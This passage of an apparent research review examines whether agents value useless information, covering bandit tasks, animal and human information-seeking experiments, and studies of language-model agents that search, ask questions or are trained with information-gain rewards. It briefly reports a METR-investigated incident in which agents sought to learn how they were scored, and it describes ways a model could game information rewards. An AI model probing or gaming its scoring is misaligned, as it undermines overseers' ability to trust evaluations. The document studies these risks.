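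The two-armed bandit shows how such a search can produce an agent that values information for its own sake. In games of five pulls, the agent without foresight earned more task reward with a bonus of 0.4 per bit than without one, so a search that counts only task reward would choose the bonus. In a game with a single pull, the agent with this bonus gives up task reward for information it can't use. The bonus makes up for the agent's lack of foresight in the longer games. The planner does just as well without a bonus, so the search would not favor adding one.

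This desire would be harmful wherever learning doesn't lead to reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) illustrates the general problem with a simple example in which an agent treats a person's means as ends and brings about outcomes that are very bad by that person's own standard.

These searches don't show that ordinary training creates a desire for information. Zheng and colleagues gave their agents a separate component for an intrinsic reward, and the search only had to determine what it rewarded. A standard network has no such component, and nobody knows how readily training on task reward would produce an equivalent.

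### A test with useless information

None of these experiments tested whether a trained agent would pay for useless information, and published tests of this kind are hard to find. The two-door game would suit such a test. The experimenter trains a network with memory, starting from random weights so that earlier training on text can't influence the result. In each round the agent can pay 0.02 to read a panel that is right 80% of the time, then choose a door and perhaps win a prize of 1. The panel is worth 0.30, so a well-trained agent should buy it. The price must be above zero because an agent that wants information only for its use has no reason to refuse a useless panel that is free.

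The experimenter trains three groups of agents, whose training includes 0%, 1% or 10% irrelevant panels. Each group needs many separately trained agents because, as Shah and colleagues note, the random starting weights can affect which of several equally successful policies a network learns. After training, the experimenter stops changing the weights, but the agents can still use their memory to learn within a game which panels are useless.

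The experimenter then offers five purchases at the same price. The table shows what four kinds of agent would do after many rounds of experience.

| Offer | Wants information for its use | Reads panels from habit | Thinks every fact will help | Wants information itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful panel, before choosing a door | Buys | Buys | Buys | Buys |
| Useful panel, after the last choice | Refuses | Buys | Buys, unless it learns better | Buys |
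| Color of a hidden ball | Refuses | Buys | Buys, unless it learns better | Buys |
| Panel that always shows the same symbol | Refuses | Buys | Refuses | Refuses |
| Fact it has just read | Refuses | Buys | Refuses | Refuses |

The last two offers provide 0 bits, so they distinguish a habit of reading panels from a desire to know. They also provide a baseline, which is needed because many training algorithms keep an agent's choices slightly random, so even an agent with no interest in panels will sometimes buy one. Purchases of the ball's color are evidence of a desire to know only if they exceed that baseline.

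An agent that keeps buying useless facts even after a lot of experience may just be slow to notice that they are useless. To test this, the experimenter can also sell a voucher that the agent could exchange for a small reward during training but no longer can. If the agent stops buying vouchers after a few rounds but keeps buying useless facts at the same price, a general failure to notice what is useless can't explain its behavior. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a similar control, a key in a grid with no door.

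Comparing the groups would show how much the behavior depends on the training tasks. If agents that never met a useless panel buy the ball's color and agents that met one 10% of the time don't, the designer can prevent the behavior by including enough useless information in training. If the 10% group also buys it, the designer should look for another cause, such as the network's design or the training algorithm.

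## Laboratory studies of people and animals that pay for useless information

Researchers have rarely tested whether trained networks will give up rewards for useless information, but they have studied similar choices in animals since the 1950s. Animals that give up rewards for information they can't use are therefore the best-studied candidates for agents that value information as an end, even though natural selection favored knowledge in their ancestors only as far as it helped them survive and reproduce.

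In the usual experiment, the subject waits for an uncertain reward and can choose to learn the result early, but can't change it. Researchers call seeking the result early non-instrumental information seeking.

### Monkeys that choose early news

In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) trained two macaques to choose between two colored targets by looking at one. A few seconds after each choice, the monkey received a large or small drink of water, each equally likely whichever target it chose. During the wait, a shape appeared. If the monkey had chosen one color, the shape showed how large the drink would be. If it had chosen the other, the shape was unrelated to the drink's size. Within days, one monkey chose the informative color about 80% of the time and the other chose it almost every time.

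The monkeys might have used the information to prepare for the drink, such as by tensing their cheeks. The researchers therefore added a second shape that always revealed the drink's size well before the water arrived, so the monkeys could choose only whether to learn it immediately or a little later. Both still preferred to learn it immediately. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the colors, the monkeys switched colors too. The monkeys gave up nothing to get the information early, so these results don't show how much they valued it.

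### What people and monkeys will pay

Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, measured how much reward 565 people and four monkeys would give up for useless information. Each person chose repeatedly between two offers. Each offer showed four stacks of coins, one of which the person would win at random, and its color indicated whether the person would see which one. On average, people gave up 1 cent of expected reward to see the result, or 17% of the average offer's value. In a similar task with juice, one monkey gave up 16%.

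People paid 1.06 cents for the cue when the reward was uncertain, but they also paid 0.72 cents when they already knew what the reward would be and the cue provided 0 bits of information. The researchers suggest that some people wanted confirmation that the money would arrive. Only the difference of 0.34 cents is good evidence that people pay to reduce uncertainty. All four monkeys also paid more when the reward was uncertain.

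Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, gave 40 people a series of lotteries, each with an even chance of winning 20 cents. While they waited for each result, five cards turned over, one every three seconds. In one set of cards, a majority of black cards meant a win, while in the other set the colors were unrelated to the result. The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, deducted only from a win. At the highest price, choosing it meant giving up a quarter of the expected winnings to know the result a few seconds early.

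People usually chose the informative cards when they were free and less often as the price rose, but some still chose them at 5 cents. Overall, people chose these cards in 44% of trials and gave up 2.9% of the available winnings. The preference did not fade over seven blocks of trials, so people were probably not just slow to notice that the information was useless. A second group of 40 people gave up 2.75%.

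People pay money for information they can't use, and *When knowledge hurts* (Bode, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports that they are also willing to receive pain in exchange for it.

### Birds that give up food

Some birds give up far more for information they can't use. *Irrational choice and the value of information* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2015) used a task that Thomas Zentall and his collaborators developed with pigeons. A bird pecks one of two keys and then waits ten seconds. After the informative key, a color immediately shows whether food will come, and food comes 20% of the time. After the other key, the color doesn't predict whether food will come, and food comes 50% of the time. Zentall's pigeons preferred the informative key, though a bird that always chooses it gets 60% less food than one that always chooses the other. In a related experiment, reported in *Gambling-like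 behavior in pigeons* (2017), birds earned an average of 51.2 rewards over five sessions when such signals were available and 91.5 when they were not.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested six starlings, then gradually made the informative key worse.

| Chance of food after the informative key | Choices of that key | Food given up | Information in the signal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.9% | 60% | 0.72 |
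| 15% | Almost all | 70% | 0.61 |
| 10% | Almost all | 80% | 0.47 |
| 5% | About 75% | About 67.5% | 0.29 |
| 0% | Very few | Very little | 0 |

At 5%, the birds varied so much that the average could be due to chance. The starlings understood what the colors meant. When they could choose between the colors directly, they preferred the color that signaled certain food to one that signaled a 50% chance of food more than 80% of the time, and they chose the color that signaled no food only about 5% of the time.

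Even pigeons do not always prefer earlier information. In *Hungry pigeons prefer sooner rare food over later likely food or faster information* (2024), hungry birds preferred a shorter wait for food over either a higher chance of food or earlier information.

### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that people find information rewarding in itself, or find uncertainty unpleasant. Bennett and colleagues modeled dislike of uncertainty as a penalty for time spent uncertain. Their model described 37 of their first 40 subjects better than one in which people cared only about money. But almost any model in which people liked getting the news would have done better than the money-only model, so this comparison doesn't show that people paid because they disliked uncertainty.

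A second explanation is **pleasure in anticipating good news**. A subject that learns a reward is coming can enjoy the prospect while it waits. Iigaya, Story and colleagues (2016), in *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice*, developed a model of this that reproduces the choices of monkeys offered different chances of early news. Psychologists who study conditioning have a similar account, in which a signal for food becomes attractive in its own right and a signal for no food has little effect. Both accounts require good news to have a stronger effect than bad news. A starling with a 10% chance of food gets nine pieces of bad news for each piece of good news, so a piece of good news must have more than nine times the effect of a piece of bad news, even before counting the food the bird gives up.

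The economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus showed in 1978 how a person could consistently have a **preference for early resolution of uncertainty**. In a simplified version of their model, a person who knows that a prize of size x is coming values it at f(x), and one who is still uncertain values the prospect at f(average prize). Suppose f(x) = x² and the prize is equally likely to be 1 or 0. Learning early is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 on average, while waiting is worth 0.5² = 0.25. The person prefers early news whenever the graph of f bends upwards, as the V-shaped curve in Good's theorem does, although here no choice depends on the news. If the graph bends downwards, the person prefers to wait. The model can describe either preference, but as Bennett and colleagues point out, it doesn't identify a mental process that would produce one.

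Vasconcelos and colleagues propose a foraging rule that works in nature but leads birds to choose badly in the laboratory. Suppose a predator searches for s seconds, chases its prey for t seconds and catches it with probability p. Ignoring eating time, its catch rate is p / (s + t). If it can tell immediately when prey will escape, it skips those chases, and its rate is p / (s + p × t). The researchers argue that birds ignore search time when they compare two options, which makes the rate for informative prey 1/t, however rarely the predator catches it. With a ten-second wait, the informative key seems to provide 0.1 meals per second and the other key 0.05. But a laboratory bird can't leave after bad news, so the informative key actually provides only 0.02.

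This rule suits nature less well than it seems to, because real predators spend time searching. With these probabilities, a predator that could abandon hopeless chases would do better with the informative prey only if each search took less than about 3.3 seconds.

The information may also have a use that the experimenter overlooked. Bari and Gershman (2025), in *The Value of Non-Instrumental Information in Anxiety*, model people who want to know the future because knowing helps them plan, even when they can't change what will happen. They found that people with more physical symptoms of anxiety more strongly preferred to have such information. Planning matters less when the wait lasts seconds and the prize is 20 cents, but people may still seek information out of habit.

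### Experiments that separate the explanations

Vasconcelos and colleagues gave another group of starlings the same signals, but only at the end of the ten-second wait. These birds almost always chose the key that provided more food, while birds that got the signals at the start of the wait chose the informative key 98% of the time. The timing of the signals therefore matters, but all four explanations predict this, because a signal at the end leaves no uncertain wait to shorten, no time to enjoy the prospect of food and no hopeless chase to abandon.

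A third group saw a signal only when no food was coming. At first these birds preferred the other key, as they should if a striking signal for food were the attraction. But as they learned how the keys worked, they switched, and eventually chose the informative key 98% of the time. This is harder to explain by attraction to a particular signal, although the birds may have learned that no signal meant food was coming.

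Comparing how much subjects seek good and bad news helps test whether they want only to reduce uncertainty. In *A selective effect of dopamine on information-seeking* (2020), people who took a placebo sought information about possible gains more than about possible losses. They paid more for information as the possible gain grew, but not as the possible loss grew. L-DOPA, a drug that raises dopamine levels, removed this difference. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* (2026) reports that rats also pursue signals of food more readily than equally informative signals of no food. Both findings support the idea that pleasant anticipation plays a role in information-seeking.

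Some theories use the same mechanism to explain why a subject likes gambles and why it likes early news about their outcomes. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues found that people mostly avoided risk and monkeys mostly sought it, yet both gave up more for early news when the reward was more uncertain. They conclude that reducing uncertainty is an incentive in its own right.

Brain recordings have not settled whether information is rewarding in itself or because anticipation is pleasant. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka found that the same dopamine neurons responded to the prospect of water and to the prospect of information about it. Brydevall, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking*, recorded electrical signals from people's scalps and concluded that their results fit both explanations.

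If ordinary conditioning explains the preference, other animals that learn by conditioning should share it. In *Do goldfish like to be informed?*, Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) gave eight goldfish more than 500 choices each between an informative and an uninformative option, both with a 50% chance of food after five seconds. The fish developed no preference, although they swam away from the feeder when a signal meant no food was coming. The researchers therefore argue that conditioning alone can't explain the preference. But the fish also showed no preference between a signal for certain food and a signal for a 50% chance. If they found the two signals equally attractive, conditioning wouldn't predict a preference for the informative option either. The researchers acknowledge that the wait may have been too short and the group too small.

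Wanting to know a result is also different from wanting to know it sooner. The monkeys, the starlings and the people who watched the cards all learned the result eventually, whatever they chose, so an agent with an undiscounted bonus for information gain would have had no reason to give up any reward. In the coin experiment, people who declined the cue did not see that trial's result and received all their winnings at the end. People behaved similarly in another version that revealed every result regardless of their choice, which suggests they cared about when they learned it as well as whether they did.

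People also seek information about how a different choice would have turned out. In *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking* (2026), 38 people played a game in which they pumped up a balloon with a hidden limit. They asked to see the limit 52% of the time after banking their winnings and 40% of the time after the balloon burst. They asked less often when seeing it took longer. Some may have hoped that knowing the limit would help them in later rounds.

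### People who would rather not know

People also avoid information, sometimes because of how it would make them feel. *Embodied Irrationality?* (2021) gives the examples of patients who don't want to know whether they carry the genes for a hereditary illness and parents who want the sex of their baby to be a surprise. An agent that wanted only to reduce uncertainty would choose to learn either fact if it were free.

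Other people avoid facts that would make it harder to do what they want. *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* (2026) describes people who care about animals but ignore information about how farms produce their meat. The usual explanation is that they want to make a selfish choice without seeming selfish, even to themselves.

In *Deliberately ignoring inequality to avoid rejecting unfair offers* (2024), 52.6% of people who could find out whether an offer was unequal chose not to. People who looked rejected 38.7% of the unfair offers, compared with 5.7% for those who didn't look. Some may have avoided the information so that they wouldn't feel they had to reject the offer, much as an agent that doubts its own reasoning can rationally refuse evidence. But people who chose to look may already have been more inclined to reject unfair offers.

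These examples don't show how much people would pay to stay ignorant. The coin experiment offers a little evidence, because a few of the 565 people placed a negative value on the cue, which implies they would give up some expected reward to avoid it. Even these people generally disliked the cue less when it resolved more uncertainty.

### Comparing animals with artificial agents

Evolution shaped what animals find rewarding over many generations, and each animal then learns from those rewards during its life. The closest parallel in machine learning is a search over reward functions. Training an agent on a fixed task reward involves no such search, so the animal experiments are weak evidence about what that training will produce.

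Bromberg-Martin, Merel and Monosov (2026, *Why do we seek information about the future?*) suggest why evolution might have favored a desire for useless information. They treat the value animals place on this information as an estimate of how much information of that kind helps in natural environments. They report that the values people and animals show are well suited to several natural problems at once. This suggests that the desire could be useful, but not that it evolved for that reason.

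A wild starling can abandon a hopeless chase, but many artificial agents have to wait until an episode ends. Researchers could train one group of networks that can leave after a signal that no reward is coming and another group that can't, then test both in the starlings' task without letting either leave. If only the first group gave up reward for the informative option, this would support the foraging explanation and show that being able to leave during training can create the preference.

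People and monkeys also valued news more when the possible rewards were more spread out, even if the news provided fewer bits. In the coin and juice experiments, Bromberg-Martin and colleagues compared two kinds of lottery. One paid a large or a small reward, each with a 50% chance. The other paid the large reward 25% of the time, the small one 25% of the time and a medium one 50% of the time. The result of the first lottery provides 1 bit and that of the second 1.5 bits, but both species valued news about the first more highly. Their preferences followed the standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards typically lie from their average. For rewards of 0, 5 and 10 cents, it is 5 cents in the first lottery and about 3.5 in the second.

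The same lotteries could help identify what a trained agent values, as long as the agent would not otherwise learn the results. An agent with a fixed bonus per bit would give up 50% more for news about the second lottery than about the first. An agent that values news as people and monkeys do would give up more for news about the first. An agent that values only task reward would give up nothing for news about either.

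## Evidence from language-model agents

If a language model seeks information it can't use, the tendency could come from the human writing in its training data, later training or its instructions, so researchers can't easily trace it to task reward. Most studies of language-model agents have the narrower aim of measuring whether the agents explore, ask questions and search as much as their tasks require.

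### Bandits described in words

In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave five-armed bandit problems to the 3-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5. Before each pull, the model received a summary of how often it had pulled each arm and the average reward from each. It then wrote out its reasoning and chose an arm.

The researchers trained the models on games of 50 pulls. One method used the bandit's own rewards. Another gave a reward of 1 whenever the model chose the same arm as UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard method that adds a bonus to each arm's average reward, with larger bonuses for arms it has seldom tried. The table shows the larger model's results in 64 games of 300 pulls.

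| Agent | Average reward | Pulls of the best arm | Pulls of the arm with the best average so far | Games with no pull of the best arm after pull 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.79 | 63.1% | 65.4% | 0% |
| Trained on the bandit's rewards | 1.01 | 79.8% | 91.7% | 4.7% |
| Trained to match UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 97.0% | 9.4% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 95.4% | 4.7% |
| Greedy (always the best average so far) | 1.01 | 71.7% | 98.3% | 25.0% |

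Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models explored too little and settled on whichever arm had given high rewards at first. The untrained model in this table instead explored too much. It never abandoned the best arm, but it spent about a third of its pulls on arms that looked worse. The prompt summarized past results and asked for step-by-step reasoning, both of which help models in such tasks, so how much a model explores may depend partly on how the experimenter presents the problem.

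Training raised the model's reward and also made it more likely to abandon the best arm, though 9.4% is only six games and 4.7% is three. The model that learned to match UCB described its own version of the method in 98% of its explanations. If n is the number of times the agent has pulled an arm and t is the number of pulls of all arms, the two bonuses are

UCB: 0.5 × √(ln t / n)

model: 0.5 × √(ln(n + 1) / n).

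For an arm the agent has tried once, the UCB bonus rises from 0.76 after 10 pulls to 1.19 after 300, so the agent eventually tries it again. The model's bonus stays at 0.42, and one bad result can rule out the arm permanently.

Chen and colleagues consider this short-sighted. But a planner with a limited number of pulls also abandons an arm when testing it again would lose more reward than the information is likely to gain. The model also got slightly more reward than UCB, even in games six times as long as those it trained on. The greedier strategy may therefore suit games of this length and fail in much longer ones. The smaller model learned only by imitating UCB, and didn't improve when the researchers rewarded it for how well its choices turned out.

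### Questions that would change the plan

In a bandit, almost everything an agent learns could help it earn more reward. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) instead mixed useful and useless facts in 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning staff. The agent's records were incomplete, and a simulated "operator" knew the missing facts. The operator sent at most 15 messages and answered only questions about specific objects, so the agent couldn't get all the missing facts by asking whether there was anything else it should know.

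An optimization program measured how much each missing fact mattered by calculating regret, the loss the agent could still suffer under the safest plan if it didn't know whether the fact was true. Unlike the value of information, regret doesn't require probabilities. But when regret is 0, one plan is best whether or not the fact is true, so the value of information is also 0.

In one task, two vehicles take people from door to door. Vehicle 1 has to return by 10:00, not 11:40 as recorded, and this changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 has to return by 10:40, which sounds just as important but does not change the plan. In another task, a factory blends candy. The true price of maltose changes the best blend, while the true price of glucose syrup reduces the highest possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best blend the same, so the agent has no need to ask about it.

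The value of a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. The regret for vehicle 1's return time is 0.353 if the agent knows only the records and 0.007 if it knows every other missing fact. The regret for a 25-minute limit on rides is 0 in the first case and 0.141 in the second.

Tang and colleagues tested four recent models once on each task. A loss of 0 means the best possible plan, and a loss of 1 means a plan that nobody could carry out.

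| Model | Questions per task | Loss when told everything | Loss of first plan when it has to ask | Loss after up to two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.62 |

The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the useful facts before their first plan, and 32–41% of the similar-sounding useless ones. This slight preference for useful facts disappeared on the 17 tasks in the main group of large problems. On those tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions but learned only 37% of the useful facts.

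An agent would be about as likely to ask for either kind of fact if it wanted information for its own sake, or if it wanted only a good plan but couldn't tell which facts would improve it. The second explanation is more likely here because the facts sounded equally important. The agents could have used their own optimization program to compare the best plans with and without a suspected restriction, then asked only about restrictions that made a difference. Their failure to choose better questions suggests they calculated the value of information badly or not at all.

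### Asking for a better answer or for more certainty

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, made an assistant do this calculation. When a user asks an ambiguous question, the assistant, called REVOIR, goes through three steps:

1. A language model proposes five things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation.
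2. For each question it could ask, the assistant simulates the user's reply under each meaning, updates the scores and estimates how good its final answer would then be.
3. It asks the best question if the expected improvement in its answer is greater than the cost of asking.

The researchers also built REIGN, a version that rewards certainty about the user's meaning instead of the quality of the answer. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability the assistant gives to each meaning, so the value of a question is its information gain, as it is for an agent whose only task is to report probabilities.

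Both versions penalize long messages, and the researchers varied how many words a message could contain before the penalty applied. The table compares the two versions on one set of ambiguous questions, using Llama 3.1 8B.

| Free words per message (assistant / user) | Questions, REVOIR | Answer score, REVOIR | Questions, REIGN | Answer score, REIGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 50 | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.96 | 0.526 |
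| 200 / 100 | 3.95 | 0.544 | 5.32 | 0.540 |
| 300 / 150 | 5.18 | 0.550 | 8.18 | 0.529 |
| 400 / 200 | 5.57 | 0.553 | 9.06 | 0.536 |

As the penalty for asking questions fell, REIGN, the version rewarded for certainty, asked many more of them without giving better answers. The difference in the number of questions is clearer than the difference in scores, which is at most about 0.02. When users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, REIGN's best score was slightly higher than REVOIR's (0.58 compared with 0.57), but REIGN needed 6.9 questions and corrections per conversation, while REVOIR needed 3.6. REVOIR often answered immediately because a correction would provide the same information as a question. The users were simulated, so the size of this reduction could differ with real people.

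When GPT-5.4-mini decided for itself whether to ask a question, it asked less as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues increased its reasoning effort, and its answers did not consistently improve. More reasoning therefore did not have the same effect as calculating the value of a question. The researchers suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to write its answer, not to consider whether it needed more information.

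Other designers have made similar choices between the two measures. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) weigh a question's expected benefit against the effort it demands from the user. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores questions by how much they reduce uncertainty about the user's goal, but its agent is meant to ask only when reducing that uncertainty would also help it use its tools.

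### Searching when there is nothing to find

An agent with a search tool has to decide whether it already knows enough. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested this in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* with 200 common-knowledge questions and 200 questions about news from two days in November 2025, after the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and xAI's Grok 4 Fast searched on 90–92% of the news questions and 1% of the common-knowledge questions. Mistral Small searched on about 20% of the news questions, although it was right 38 of the 39 times it searched.

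Some of this selectivity was a response to the wording of the questions. More than half of the news questions contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent", but only one of the common-knowledge questions did. Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored the models from −1 to 1 on whether they acted on gaps in their knowledge. Without such cues, the scores of the two selective models fell from 0.83–0.85 to 0.57–0.58.

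Looking up a fact that a model can already recall provides almost no information, so even a model that sought information for its own sake would have no reason to do it. These two models may therefore seek information for its own sake even though they rarely searched without need.

Other agents search more than they need to. *Search Wisely* (2025) counts a search as unnecessary if the agent gives an equivalent answer to the same query without it. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that agents often use tools for questions they could answer directly. A simple classifier could predict from a model's internal activity whether it needed the tool, and using these predictions to decide when to call tools reduced unnecessary calls.

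Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, found an even sharper split between agents' judgments and their actions. Their agents answered questions that required two facts and could take up to eight actions, such as searching or giving an answer. In one condition, the search tool was broken and returned only paragraphs about other questions. The researchers used a copy of the conversation to ask each agent whether the latest result was useful, so that the question wouldn't affect the agent's behavior. The agents called these results useless 97–100% of the time.

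Most of the agents kept searching even after judging five results in a row useless. At that point, five of the seven answered at most 7% of questions. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one unprompted. When the researchers' program forced it to answer, it was right on 114.

The original instructions mentioned neither the limit on actions nor that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so continuing to search may have seemed harmless. But when the researchers stated both, the three smallest models still mostly waited until the last action to answer. Doubling the limit moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth and did not improve their results. They behaved the same way when the instructions also set a penalty of 0.05 per call and a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

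Another test suggests that agents that pay for results they consider useless do so out of a habit of searching, rather than because they want information for its own sake. The agents had a broken search tool and a second one that worked, which was described as slower and more expensive and recommended for when the first was not useful. By the fourth action, Llama 3.1 had switched tools on only 17% of questions and Qwen 2.5 on 49%. An agent that wanted the answer or was curious about the subject should have switched. The agents may also have ignored the price, since it was only a sentence in the instructions and these models often failed to follow other instructions about when to stop.

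### Training that pays for useful information

Designers can also reward a search agent for what it finds at each step. With task reward alone, an agent might search five times and receive only one reward, for its final answer. Many training methods compare several attempts at the same question and reinforce those that did better than average. If every attempt fails, they all receive the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the question.

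Wang et al. (2026), in *Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization*, add a reward for each turn that makes the model more confident in the correct answer, which the training program already knows. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) gives the reward as

reward for a turn = log P(correct answer, after the turn) − log P(correct answer, before the turn).

On the final turn, the model receives a separate reward for how closely its answer matches the correct one. Suppose the model initially gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1, which rises to 0.2 after one search and 0.8 after a second. In base-2 logarithms, the searches earn 1 and 2 bits. An interesting but irrelevant page earns 0, and a misleading page that lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.4 loses 1 bit.

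This reward is much closer to the value of information than a bonus for surprise or novelty is. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the average reward equals the information gain about the answer, and learning anything else earns no reward. As with a potential-based bonus, the model can't collect the same gain twice without losing it in between. But the training method rescales the turn rewards and the final reward separately, so this protection may not carry over exactly into what the model learns.

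The choice of formula affects which discoveries are rewarded most. *A²TGPO* (2026) describes the reward as the change in probability. A clue that raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.02 then gets a reward of 0.01, while one that raises it from 0.5 to 0.9 gets 0.4. If the reward is instead the change in the base-2 logarithm of the probability, the first clue gets 1 bit and the second gets 0.85.

Wang et al. report that their method produced more accurate answers than strong competing methods and learned more from the same amount of data. This supports rewarding information about the answer, but it does not show that rewarding learning in general would help. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same kind of signal to decide which partial searches to continue during training, so the signal affects which attempts the model learns from.

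A model might still earn these rewards without finding anything. If the probability depends on the model's own notes, for example, the model could raise it by writing down a guess it had already made. *CIGPO* (2026) calculates the probability from only the question and the evidence, using a frozen copy of the model, which should prevent this. It also gives a search no discounted credit for gains in later turns, so a search that only makes the next one possible may earn little.

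Conversations may have no known answer to measure against. *InfoPO* (2026) instead rewards a model according to how much the latest reply changes its next action. The training program compares the probability of that action with the reply visible and with the reply hidden. If a user replies "Thursday" and this raises the probability of booking Thursday from 0.1 to 0.8, the reward is 3 bits.

But not every change in what the model does is an improvement. A model could earn a high reward for pointlessly asking the user for a random word and repeating it. Belikov's imagined agent similarly gains empowerment by filling a notebook with random letters. *InfoPO* combines its bonus with task reward and reports that high information rewards occurred mainly at steps relevant to the task.

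### Observed behavior and stated curiosity

Outside controlled tests, it is harder to establish an agent's goals and how useful the information is. In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of one incident and judged that the agents involved seemed mainly motivated by understanding how they were scored.

The agent may have sought this knowledge because knowing how the scoring works would help it get a high score, or it may have wanted the knowledge for its own sake. Either motive would lead an agent to seek the same facts, so we can't tell from the incident which one it had.

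A model's own account of its motives can't settle the matter either, whether it claims to be curious or denies it. Language models learn from text in which people often explain their actions by saying they were curious, so a model can give that explanation whatever caused its behavior. In the experiments above, what models said also didn't match what they did. Zhang and colleagues' agents called results useless but kept asking for more. Chen and colleagues' model regularly described a formula for choosing arms but often miscalculated it, and when its choice departed from the formula, it picked the arm with the best average more than 86% of the time.

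Researchers could run the useless-panel test on language models by adapting Tang and colleagues' planning tasks. They would tell the agent which facts can't affect the plan and deduct part of its score for every question it asks. How often it asks about facts already in its records would serve as the baseline for asking out of habit.
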